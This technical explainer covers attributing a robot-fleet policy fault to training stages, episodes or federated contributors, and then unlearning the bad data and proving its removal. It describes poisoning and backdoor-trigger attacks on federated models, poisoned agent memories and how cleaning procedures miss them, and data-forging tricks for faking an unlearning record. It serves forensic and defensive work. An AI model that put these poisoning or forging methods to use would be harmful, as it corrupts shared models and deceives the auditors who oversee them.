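An auditor who can't trace a fault to a particular episode may still be able to trace it to a stage of training. For the phone fleet, the stages might be the base model, the human demonstrations, the corrections and each later update. The company would then know whether to search its own recordings or contact the base model's supplier.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a finished model would differ if one stage had never happened. They start with the change that a training step made to the weights, then follow that change through every later step. In the simplest case, the calculation is

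*Δ*ₖ₊₁ ≈ (*I* − *η*ₖ(*H*ₖ + *λI*)) *Δ*ₖ

Here *Δ*ₖ is the difference in weights at step *k* between the real training run and one that skipped the earlier step. *I* is the identity matrix, *η*ₖ is the size of the training step, and *H*ₖ describes the curvature of the error on the data used at that step. The constant *λ* is the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Multiplying the final difference by the gradient of the behaviour gives the effect of one step. The effect of a stage is the sum of the effects of its steps.

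Zhang and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining image and text models with a stage left out. For a model that detects toxic comments, the correlation between the estimated and real effects ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across stages. For a model that recognises hair colour in photographs, it was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third.

In theory, the possible error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the start of the stage. Early stages, including the base model's training, are therefore the hardest to assess. The method also struggled to pick out planted examples when the researchers spread them evenly across the training data. A drifting sensor that affected a few episodes in every update would leave a similarly faint pattern.

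The effect of an example can also change during training. Lee and colleagues show this in a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. Early on, the example of a dog helps the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network is learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example makes the sparrow harder to learn. In a retraining experiment, briefly removing an example had the greatest effect when its measured influence was highest.

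A score calculated from the final policy could therefore miss an episode that mattered mainly at an earlier stage of training. Calculating influence at several saved checkpoints would help. For their stage estimates, Zhang and colleagues also need the training settings and the training program's internal state at each step, although they suggest that major checkpoints might be enough for a rougher version.

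### How an auditor could test a suspect

Suppose the auditor of the phone fleet knows that version 181 grips too hard and that it was trained on snapshot 31, starting from version 180. The auditor should first load version 180 and measure its grip. If it also grips too hard, the fault arose before the training on snapshot 31, and ranking the episodes in that snapshot would point to the wrong data.

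If version 180 grips gently, the auditor can rank the 2,400 episodes by their influence on grip force at the moment the gripper closes. The auditor should then apply the kind of controls that Nautiyal used, such as ranking the same episodes by gradient size, by how often they were sampled in training and by how typical they are. If one of these simpler rankings puts mostly the same episodes at the top, the influence scores have added little evidence about the grip. Repeating the influence ranking with other random seeds and new robot attempts would show whether the top episodes stay the same.

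The auditor can then retrain from version 180 in three ways: on all the episodes, on all but the 50 most suspect, and on all but 50 others chosen at random. With three seeds for each, the nine runs would take about three days on one set of machines, at seven to eight hours per run. If the grip becomes gentle only when the suspect episodes are left out, they probably include the cause.

To narrow the search further, the auditor could remove half the suspects at a time. If a single episode is responsible, six more rounds would be enough to find it, bringing the total to about three weeks. If several episodes teach the same flaw, this search could fail, and the auditor would have to treat the 50 suspects as a group.

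All of this requires the original recordings. If the company kept only hashes and lineage entries, the auditor can list the 2,400 episodes but can't find out which of them taught the grip.

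## Can a fault be traced to the robot or company that contributed it?

An auditor can search 2,400 episodes only if someone holds them all. The 96-robot fleet uploads its recordings to one cloud, but competing companies may refuse to share theirs because warehouse video shows their customers' products and their workers. They can still train a policy together without exchanging recordings. The auditor then has to find out whose contribution caused the fault, often without seeing any of the episodes.

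### Training together without sharing recordings

In *federated learning*, each contributor trains the shared model on its own data and keeps that data to itself. Each round has four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to the contributors.
2. Each contributor trains it on its own recordings.
3. Each sends back only the change in the weights, called a *model update*.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to contributors with more data, and applies the result to the shared model.

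A contributor can be one robot or a whole company. If a company sends one update for all its robots, an auditor can trace a fault, such as gripping too hard, only as far as the company. The company then needs its own records to find the robot responsible.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) explains that a server may be able to infer a contributor's private data from its update. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by hiding the individual updates and revealing only their sum.

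Suppose updates from companies A, B and C would raise the robots' grip force by 0, 0 and 9 newtons respectively. In the simplest audit, the server compares the three numbers and flags C as the outlier. One common form of secure aggregation prevents this by having each pair of companies agree on a secret random number, which one company adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| Company | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
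|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +40, +70 | 110 |
| B | 0 | −40, +20 | −20 |
| C | 9 | −70, −20 | −81 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the total is right, but updates of 3, 3 and 3 could have produced the same total. A log of the uploads would not help, because it would contain only 110, −20 and −81.

### FLForensics: keep the updates and score them later

Researchers now build on tracing methods that date from 2024. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLForensics, which works on classifiers trained by ordinary federated learning, without secure aggregation. During training, the server saves the shared model and every contributor's update at regular intervals, every ten rounds by default.

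Later, someone finds an input *x* to which the model gives the wrong answer *y*. The server then calculates a score for each contributor *i*:

*s*ᵢ = −Σ *α*ₜ ∇*ℓ*(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *g*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

The sum runs over the checkpoints *t*. *w*ₜ is the shared model, *g*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the contributor's update and *α*ₜ is the learning rate. *ℓ* is the model's error if we treat the wrong answer as correct, so a positive score means the contributor's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Like an influence function, the score requires no retraining.

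A policy might have a single weight, its grip force, currently set to 10 newtons. If the wrong answer is 25 newtons and the error is half the squared difference between the two, the gradient is 10 − 25 = −15. With a learning rate of 1, an update that raises the grip by 0.5 newtons scores 7.5, and one that lowers it by 0.1 newtons scores −1.5.

A contributor can score high without having taught the policy anything wrong. For example, a company that packs heavy boxes may have correctly taught it to use 25 newtons on them. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, *s*′ᵢ, for the same answer to an unrelated input, such as a random image. The heavy-box company should score high on both, while a contributor that taught the wrong answer only for phones should score high only on the first.

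The software groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average first score is positive. It divides each remaining group's average second score by its average first score, and flags every group whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all these groups combined. Suppose two groups of equal size remain. The corrupt contributors average 8 on the first score and 1 on the second, while the heavy-box companies average 6 on both. The combined ratio is 7/14, or 0.5. The software flags the corrupt contributors, whose ratio is 0.125, and clears the heavy-box companies, whose ratio is 1.

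Jia and colleagues planted faults in four image datasets and one dataset of tweets. Most of their tests had 100 contributors, 20 of them corrupt. Their method, FLForensics, classified 95–100% of contributors correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. The saved models and updates took up 3–22 GB, but the models were small. For a policy with 3 billion weights, updates from 96 robots at 100 checkpoints would take up about 58 terabytes, roughly as much as three days of the fleet's full recordings.

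A serious weakness of the flagging rule is that it will flag somebody whenever any group has a positive score, even if nobody is corrupt. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. In one test, the planted trigger was so small that the model did not learn the fault, and FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 corrupt ones. Jia and colleagues offer a preliminary check for whether an error came from planted data at all. In a test with 50 ordinary errors and 50 planted ones, it correctly identified 98% of the ordinary errors and 96% of the planted ones.

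### UTrace: trace the owner while the data stays hidden

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, start from a different arrangement, in which contributors do not train anything themselves. Each data owner splits its data into coded pieces and spreads them over several servers, so that no server can read the data alone. The servers then train a model together using *secure multi-party computation*, a way of calculating with data that none of them can see. UTrace adds these steps:

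1. At checkpoints during training, the servers calculate a gradient for every training example, using only the last layers of the model, and store it in compressed form.
2. When someone reports a fault, they calculate the gradient for the fault too.
3. They measure how closely each example's gradient points in the same direction as the fault's.
4. Each owner's score is the average for its most similar examples, typically the top 32 in the tests on images.
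5. The software ranks the owners and flags any whose score exceeds a threshold.

Step 4 stops a large dataset from hiding a few bad examples. Suppose 32 of an owner's 5,000 examples have a similarity of 0.9 to the fault and the rest have 0. The average over all 5,000 is 0.006, but the average over the top 32 is 0.9.

UTrace also works better than a leave-one-out test when several owners teach the same fault, because an example's similarity to the fault doesn't depend on whether another owner supplied a copy.

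Rose and colleagues tried ten attacks on four datasets of images, film reviews and software files, with ten data owners, one to four of them corrupt. They set the threshold so it should flag about 0.1% of honest owners. The table shows the share of corrupt owners that UTrace flagged for four attacks on one image dataset.

| What the corrupt data contained | One corrupt owner | Four corrupt owners |
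|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on images with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels on one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Correct labels on subtly altered images, aimed at one target image | 50.0% | 0% |
| Correct labels on subtly altered images, aimed at a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The ranking can still be useful when the threshold fails. In the third row, UTrace flagged none of the four corrupt owners, but the top-ranked owner was corrupt in every test. An auditor could use the ranking to decide whose sensors to check first.

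Robot 17's case probably lies closer to the top half of the table, because the command that the policy copies was itself wrong.

Preparing the stored gradients for a dataset of small images took 374 hours if the servers could be trusted to follow the rules, and 1,372 hours (nearly two months) with protection against servers that cheat. After that, each trace on a local network took under a minute without the protection and about three and a half minutes with it. Over a simulated long-distance connection, those times rose to nearly two hours and just over six hours. So much preparation for a small image classifier makes the method look impractical for a robot policy with billions of weights.

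### Tracing through secure aggregation

Secure aggregation can give the server sums for several overlapping groups of contributors instead of one sum for everybody. In *FedGT*, the server tests each group's sum for signs of corruption. Suppose one of five contributors is corrupt, and the groups are {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If both groups fail the test, contributor 2 is corrupt. If only the first fails, it is 1 or 4. Using more and smaller groups narrows the search but protects privacy less. If several contributors are corrupt, every group may fail, and the method then flags everyone.

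*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) estimates a contributor's update by taking the summed updates of a group that includes the contributor and subtracting those of a group that doesn't. Suppose A, B, C and D have updates of 1, 2, 3 and 9. Subtracting the sum for B and C from the sum for D, A and B gives 12 − 5 = 7 as an estimate for D. Another pair, D, A and C against A and B, gives 13 − 3 = 10. The average is 8.5, and with more random pairs it tends towards the true value of 9. The software rejects pairs that would reveal D's update exactly, such as D, A and B against A and B, but the estimates still reveal some information to the server that full secure aggregation would have hidden.

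The researchers tried to identify which contributors had trained a language model on watermarked documents without permission. These contributors sent honest updates, so the test is more relevant to faulty robots than one with saboteurs. Three of the ten contributors had used the documents. In all four main set-ups, FedAttr identified all three and flagged nobody else. It added 6.3% to the training time. As published, FLForensics found none of the three, because its grouping method does not work with so few contributors. An adapted version flagged 19–24% of the innocent contributors.

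A simpler method that scored each contributor's update directly flagged 57–71% of the innocent contributors, because their updates started from a shared model that had already learned the watermark. A healthy robot that starts from a hard-gripping policy would look faulty for the same reason. FedAttr subtracts the shared model's own score from each contributor's. For example, if the shared policy grips at 20 newtons, and robot 60's update raises that to 20.1 while robot 17's raises it to 21, their scores are 0.1 and 1. FedAttr then combines the scores from several rounds, so that a weak but consistent effect stands out.

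This works less well when contributors' data differ greatly for other reasons. With very uneven data, FedAttr found only 67% of the contributors that had used the documents, and with even more uneven data it also wrongly flagged 11% of those that had not.

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces individual answers from a language model. The software calculates what parts of the model would have produced with each contributor's weights, then gives most credit to the contributor whose weights best support the words in the answer. In the tests, naming any contributor with the planted phrase counted as correct. With six contributors, two of whom had the phrase, the software was right 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. With 55 contributors, 25 of whom had it, the software was right more than 92% of the time, compared with 45% for random guesses.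 The method needs every contributor's separate model, which secure aggregation would hide.

None of these tests used robots. The closest application is *FedTrident* (2026), a design for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road conditions. Its server lowers the rating of any vehicle whose updates look malicious and eventually blacklists it. Vehicles use pseudonyms, which the server can link across rounds of one training process but not across separate training processes. A robot fleet would need a similar way to link identities, because otherwise a robot that received a new identity after every crash would lose its record of past faults.

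### Would these methods find robot 17?

Suppose a fleet switches to federated learning, with each robot as a contributor, and robot 17's sensor later drifts. In another fleet, the contributors are companies, and one honest company has mounted its cameras 2 cm too far to the left. Its recordings pair shifted images with correct movements, so the shared policy learns to reach slightly to one side. The methods depend on four assumptions, which fit the two cases differently.

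| Assumption | Robot 17 | Miscalibrated cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can reproduce the fault | Yes, with an independent force gauge | Yes, but perhaps only on robots with correctly mounted cameras |
| The server kept updates or gradients | Only if someone planned for it | Only if someone planned for it |
| Bad contributors are a minority | Yes, 1 in 96 | Not if most companies bought the same faulty mount |
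| Contributors differ enough to tell apart | Yes at first, but less once others copy the grip | Yes, but differences between warehouses may look similar |

Many companies would not have the stored updates that tracing requires. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, note that large training projects typically do not keep gradients, which rules out methods such as FLForensics and UTrace. Their alternative, designed for code-writing models, searches the training data instead, but in federated learning the server doesn't have that data.

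FLForensics can also fail when too few robots are at fault, as with robot 17. Jia and colleagues tested it with 10–40% of contributors corrupt, whereas robot 17 is about 1% of its fleet. Their default settings require a group to have at least seven members, so robot 17 cannot form one alone. If the software put robot 17 in a group with healthy robots, it would flag or clear them all together. If it treated robot 17 as an outlier, any groups with positive scores would contain only healthy robots, and it would flag at least one of those groups.

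The company with the misplaced cameras may have no reason to suspect itself, because its own robots see through the same cameras and so may work well. Its updates may stand out, but so might those of a company with unusual shelves or lighting. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a test aimed at the fault, such as measuring how far to the left each update makes a robot reach.

### Why most accusations could be wrong

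In one of its main tests, FLForensics flagged all 20 corrupt contributors and 3 of the 80 honest ones. A flagged contributor was therefore corrupt in 20 cases out of 23, or 87%. Suppose the same error rates held in a fleet of 96 robots with one corrupt contributor. If *p* is the share of contributors that are corrupt, *d* the share of those that the method catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it flags, the chance that a flagged contributor is corrupt is

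*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 1/96, *d* is 1 and *f* is 3/80, which gives 22%. On average, the method would flag robot 17 and between three and four healthy robots. It would be as accurate as before, but most of the robots it flagged would be healthy because there are so many more healthy robots in the fleet.

The true figure could be even lower, because some faults aren't caused by a corrupt robot. Suppose a corrupt robot caused only one in ten of the faults the company investigates. Over ten investigations, the method would correctly flag one robot and wrongly flag about 36, so fewer than 3% of the flagged robots would be corrupt. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest robots, as UTrace's threshold is meant to, and still caught every corrupt one, about half of the flagged robots would be corrupt.

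Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. Their method also assumes that people report faults honestly, but someone could file a false report to incriminate a competitor. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a single participant can also distort contribution scores, including those of honest participants, without making the shared model less accurate.

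Even correctly identifying a contributor doesn't establish fault. FLForensics defines malicious contributors by the effect of their updates, so it can't distinguish a saboteur from the company with the misplaced cameras. *FedGT* counts hardware malfunction as one way a contributor can become "malicious". For robot 17, the responsibility might lie with whoever wrote the labelling rule, a manufacturer that supplied a defective batch of sensors, or a company that skipped a calibration. The update would look the same in every case, so the auditor has to inspect the sensor, the maintenance records and the labelling rule before blaming anyone.

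## Can a corrupted source be removed everywhere, and the removal proved?

Suppose the auditor has tested the old force sensor and confirmed that the fleet learned its hard grip from robot 17. The company now has to find and repair everything that came from robot 17's bad episodes. It may also have to convince a customer or regulator that it has done so.

### Finding every copy

The company can follow the lineage graph forward from episode 5012 to list version 181, the later policies descended from it and the robots that used them. Any written rules, summaries, search indexes and backups made from the same episodes also belong on that list.

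Nearly everything the fleet has learned since then may descend from episode 5012, so the company should test the items on the list before deleting them. An engineer can hand a phone to a robot running each policy on the list. That includes policies trained only on shirt-folding episodes, because a flaw can pass through data that looks clean.

The company should stop the spread before it repairs anything. It can switch the fleet back to version 180 and pause training. If the robots get their actions from the cloud, as in the 96-robot fleet, the switch takes effect almost at once. If they run the policy on board, every robot has to receive the old version. Suppose robot 72 downloaded version 181 and then lost its connection for a week. It will keep gripping too hard, and when it reconnects it will upload a week of successful hard grips to a pool that the company has just cleaned. The server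 should therefore check which policy version produced an episode before accepting it.

Copies at other companies are harder to remove. If a partner has fine-tuned version 181, the result has different weights and probably a different name. The company can send a recall notice, but the partner has to search its own systems. A list of file hashes would help the partner find exact copies, but not recordings it has compressed or converted. The notice should therefore also give robot 17's serial number, the affected dates and a test for the hard grip.

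### Cleaning up stored memories

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested seven ways to clean a software agent's memory after an attack. The test plants 30 harmful entries of five kinds, runs a cleaning procedure and calculates a score:

score = [2*ER* / (*E* + *R*)] × *S*, where *E* is the share of harmful entries removed, *R* measures how much useful memory survives and *S* measures how well the store resists the harmful entries coming back.

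The first part is the harmonic mean of *E* and *R*. A procedure that removed 80% of the harmful entries, kept 90% of the useful ones and had an *S* of 0.9 would score about 0.76. A procedure that does nothing or wipes the whole memory scores zero.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result of the seven. A set of detectors for suspicious content scored only 0.036. They search for typical signs of an attack and for leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements. The detectors would also miss a false entry such as "Grip phones at 25 newtons".

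A fleet would have trouble using the winning method unchanged, because robot 17 was a trusted source. The company would first have to mark the robot's entries as untrusted from the date of its sensor's last correct reading.

One kind of planted entry hid a harmful instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. A robot's version might be "this phone has a glass back, so grip it at 25 newtons". No automatic method that spared the useful memories removed any of these entries. Munirathinam's tool sets suspected entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam built both the tool and the test, so someone else needs to check the scores.

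Even a successful delete command may leave the content in place. By default, memorywire hides entries instead of erasing them, so that an engineer can undo a mistake. Cognee, one of the memory systems it connects to, doesn't reveal its permanent record identifiers through its public interface, so a command to delete a specific entry did nothing. After a deletion, the company should search for the entry again.

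When someone already knows which entry is bad, deleting it usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted a known harmful entry and let the agent search its memory again, since the search might now return different entries. The agent returned to clean behaviour in more than 90% of the cases analysed, at all three difficulty levels. Keeping the good memories is harder. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model, found this to be the main obstacle to selective repair.

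### Retraining without the source

The surest way to remove bad data's influence from policy weights is to retrain without that data, which researchers call *exact unlearning*. If version 180 grips gently, the company can restart training from it and leave out robot 17's bad episodes. It also has to leave out hard grips that healthy robots recorded later, or the new policy will learn the flaw from them.

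Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, describe a method called SISA that reduces the amount of retraining:

1. Divide the data into separate groups, or *shards*, and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the model after each slice.
3. Combine the models' answers when the system is in use.
4. To delete an example, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

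If the example to be removed is in the second-to-last slice, SISA repeats only the last two training stages of one model. In earlier tests, SISA was 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch.

The number of shards a removal affects depends on how the fleet's data is divided. Suppose a company splits the data from 96 robots into six shards. If it keeps each robot's episodes together, with 16 robots to a shard, removing robot 17's episodes affects one shard. If it scatters episodes at random, removing ten bad ones affects about five of the six shards on average.

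With SISA, though, each model learns from fewer robots, and smaller fleets did worse at phone packaging in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Combining six models might recover some of that loss, but averaging their actions could steer a robot into a vase that each model alone would have avoided. The shards also don't stay separate in a fleet that keeps learning, because if the combined policy picks up robot 17's grip, robots in all six shards will start recording it.

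### Editing the policy instead

*Approximate unlearning* changes the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining. One method records the update from each training example and later subtracts those that came from unwanted examples. This is quick, but it can't undo the unwanted examples' effect on later updates, which started from weights those examples had changed. Another common method, *gradient ascent*, trains the policy to do worse on the unwanted examples, but this can easily damage everything else it has learned.

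*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) tested unlearning in OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion weights. The method edits the parts of the policy that process images, link images to language and choose actions. On tasks drawn from Open X-Embodiment, the edited policy scored 78 for task success, compared with 40 after unlearning by gradient ascent. Its accuracy on behaviour it was meant to keep still fell by 0.21, compared with 0.45 for gradient ascent.

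The unwanted behaviour also partly returned when Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, as a company might do to fit it on a robot. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8%, so an engineer should test the compressed policy that the robots will run as well as the original. Ranjan and Polyzou used benchmarks, not new trials on physical robots, and state that their method doesn't guarantee erasure.

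A company can also remove a behaviour without knowing which data taught it. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding the object. They looked for patterns in the policy's internal signals that were strong during these failures and weak otherwise. They then trained the policy to weaken five of these and strengthen five associated with success.

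In simulation, the edit cut the share of runs with this mistake from 55.0% to 33.5%, averaged over two policies. The share that succeeded without the mistake rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. About 89% of the behaviour that was good before the edit stayed good. Gradient ascent, by contrast, left one policy with no successes and the other with a 4.8% success rate. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, the edit raised the rate of mistake-free success by an average of 20 percentage points.

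The same approach might work for the hard grip, with recordings of hard and gentle grips as the examples. But a third of the simulated runs still contained the mistake, and the edit is not designed to remove any particular robot's data.

### The behaviour can go while the data stays

Removal can mean stopping a behaviour, such as the hard grip that is breaking a customer's phones, or ending the policy's dependence on particular data, such as a video that a warehouse worker has asked the company to erase. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of removal on the same real-robot policies, and the results often differed.

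A robot arm learned to place a cup from 130 demonstrations. In 30 of them, the demonstrator released the cup in the wrong place, which knocked over the target object. The researchers treated those 30 as withdrawn and compared a policy retrained on the other 100 with several edited ones. They did this for a small policy, ACT, and a much larger one, π₀.₅. They scored 20 trials of each policy from video, without knowing which policy was in control.

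| Policy | Successes with ACT | Successes with π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 30 demonstrations | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| Edited towards the actions in similar good demonstrations | 18/20 | 17/20 |
| Trained further on the good demonstrations | 9/20 | 18/20 |
| Edited by gradient ascent | 7/20 | 8/20 |
| Unedited | 5/20 | 2/20 |

The best edit of ACT came close to retraining. The researchers used a *membership test* to check whether the withdrawn data had left a trace in the weights. A policy usually makes smaller errors on demonstrations it was trained on, so the test compares its errors on the 30 withdrawn demonstrations with its errors on ten similar ones that were never used in training. The score is the chance that the policy makes a smaller error on a withdrawn demonstration than on an unused one. The retrained policy scored 0.639, above the 0.5 expected by chance, probably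 because the groups were so small. The unedited policy scored 1.000, and so did the edited policy that succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

The edit had changed only the moments when the bad demonstrations went wrong, about 8.6% of their frames. At those moments, the edited policy's errors were close to the retrained policy's. Over the last part of the demonstrations, its errors were still only a fifth as large as the retrained policy's, so it had clearly retained what it had learned from them. Similarly, an edit that corrects the moment when the gripper closes could leave the policy with what it learned from the rest of robot 17's recording.

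Gradient ascent could have the opposite effect. In one training run, it lowered the membership score to 0.533, so the withdrawn demonstrations no longer stood out. But the policy's errors on them were 83% larger than the retrained policy's, a sign that someone had tampered with it. Its actions had also moved further from the retrained policy's. The same procedure on two other copies of ACT left scores of 0.913 and 0.863. In a separate simulated comparison, one method produced a policy that matched the retrained one almost exactly on the membership test but could no longer do the task.

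A test of behaviour also needs to measure more than the success rate. Li and colleagues compared the actions of edited and retrained policies in the same situations. Retraining twice gives slightly different policies, so they measured only the difference beyond that normal variation. By this measure, the best edit of ACT closed 24.9% of the gap to the retrained policy at the moments it targeted. Further training of π₀.₅ gave 18 successes but closed only 4.6% of its gap. Success also depended on where the cup started. The unedited π₀.₅ policy worked from two of the 20 positions, so a short test from those two would have missed the problem.

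Finally, the researchers combined the behaviour and membership tests to compare each edited version of ACT with 19 retrained ones. Every edited version was more unusual than all 19, which gives the smallest *p*-value possible with 19 comparisons, 1/20 or 0.05. This test can show that a removal failed, but passing it would not prove that the data was gone, because a different test might still detect it.

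These results come from one kind of task, and the researchers tested the policies one after another, so changes in the equipment could have affected the comparison. The best edit also needs good demonstrations of the same situations. In a simulated task where whole demonstrations pursued the wrong goal, only 3.65% of the frames in those demonstrations met this condition, below the team's preset minimum of 5%. This kind of edit should work better for a hard grip, because the other 95 robots can supply gentle grips in nearly identical scenes.

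### Why the weights can't prove it

The membership test requires access to the withdrawn recordings and a retrained policy for comparison. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why an outsider can't determine which data a company used by inspecting the finished weights instead.

Each training step usually depends on a small batch of examples only through their average gradient, and different batches can have the same average, just as different sets of robot updates can. If every batch containing the unwanted example could be replaced by one without it that gave the same update, training would end with the same weights, so those weights could have come from training with or without the example.

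Thudi and colleagues showed that, for standard models and datasets, training without a given piece of data can produce nearly the same weights as training with it. A dishonest company could therefore present a false training history and claim to have removed the data without changing the model. The researchers concluded that the weights alone are not enough to support such a claim, and that a company must show it carried out a suitable removal procedure.

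This trick would do little to hide a grip already known to be too hard. If the weights haven't changed, the robots still squeeze too hard, and a customer can detect that with a force gauge. The trick is a bigger threat when a worker wants a video erased or when nobody knows how to trigger the flaw.

Later work found the trick harder to carry out than it first seemed. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) considered an inspector who repeats some of the steps in the training log. The repeated results never match the log perfectly, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. But existing substitution methods often left mismatches several orders of magnitude larger than this rounding error, so the inspector could detect them. Exact substitutes may exist in theory, but finding one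 that is also a valid image or label may be too hard in practice.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare substitutes are. Under certain mathematical conditions, the volume of possible examples that could stand in for a given one shrinks at least as fast as

*ε*^((*d* − *r*)/2)

Here *ε* is how closely the gradients must match, *d* is the number of values in an example, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. If *d* − *r* is 20, requiring a match ten times closer shrinks this limit by a factor of 10 billion. A random example is then very unlikely to match, and one built to match may look unusual enough for a statistical test to detect.

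Robot data could be an awkward case because consecutive frames are often almost identical and thousands of packing episodes look much the same, so a suitable substitute may already be in the pool. Both replies also require more than the final weights. Suliman and colleagues need a log with the batches and intermediate versions of the model, and the statistical test needs the data that the company claims to have used. If the company kept neither the log nor the data, the inspector cannot make either check.

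### What a cryptographic proof would add

A company may be unwilling to show an inspector its recordings and policy. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets it prove a statement about them without revealing them. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its dataset, which keeps the contents hidden and prevents the company from changing them later. After retraining, it publishes a commitment to the new policy and a proof that this policy was trained on the committed data minus the items the company had to remove.

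*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives every piece of data a hidden switch. Turning the switch off removes the data from every gradient calculation, and a proof shows that the company applied the switches correctly. The method can remove a whole example or only part of one, such as the pixels that show a worker's face. It also hides how many items the company removed.

The system selects batches using random numbers that anyone can verify, so the company can't choose convenient ones. Random selection doesn't help if the remaining data includes a near-copy of the removed example, since the copy can teach the model the same thing. So the company must also prove how similar the remaining examples' updates are to the removed one's, and the system flags close matches. In a robot fleet, this could flag a large part of the pool. Some matches would be healthy robots' copies of the hard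 grip, but many might be ordinary packing episodes.

The proof takes computation on top of full retraining, because it has to cover the gradient calculations. For a policy with 3 billion weights, a single training example involves billions of multiplications. Weng and colleagues judged purely cryptographic proofs a poor fit for practical services and instead used *trusted hardware*, a protected area of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement of what it ran. This takes less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the outsider has to trust the chip's maker. The version in wide use in 2022 also gave programs only about 94 MB of memory, far less than a single phone packaging episode takes up. Their design therefore keeps most of the data outside the protected area and checks it for changes whenever the program needs it.

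If another robot had the same sensor fault, the hard grip can remain even when either kind of proof is correct, so someone has to measure the grip as well.

Weng and colleagues also warn that a dishonest company could remove the data from one model but keep using another, so they require proof that the answers customers receive come from the retrained model. In a cloud-controlled fleet, the same check could cover each set of actions sent to a robot. Robots that run the policy on board would each have to prove which version they had loaded, and robot 72 can't do that until it reconnects.
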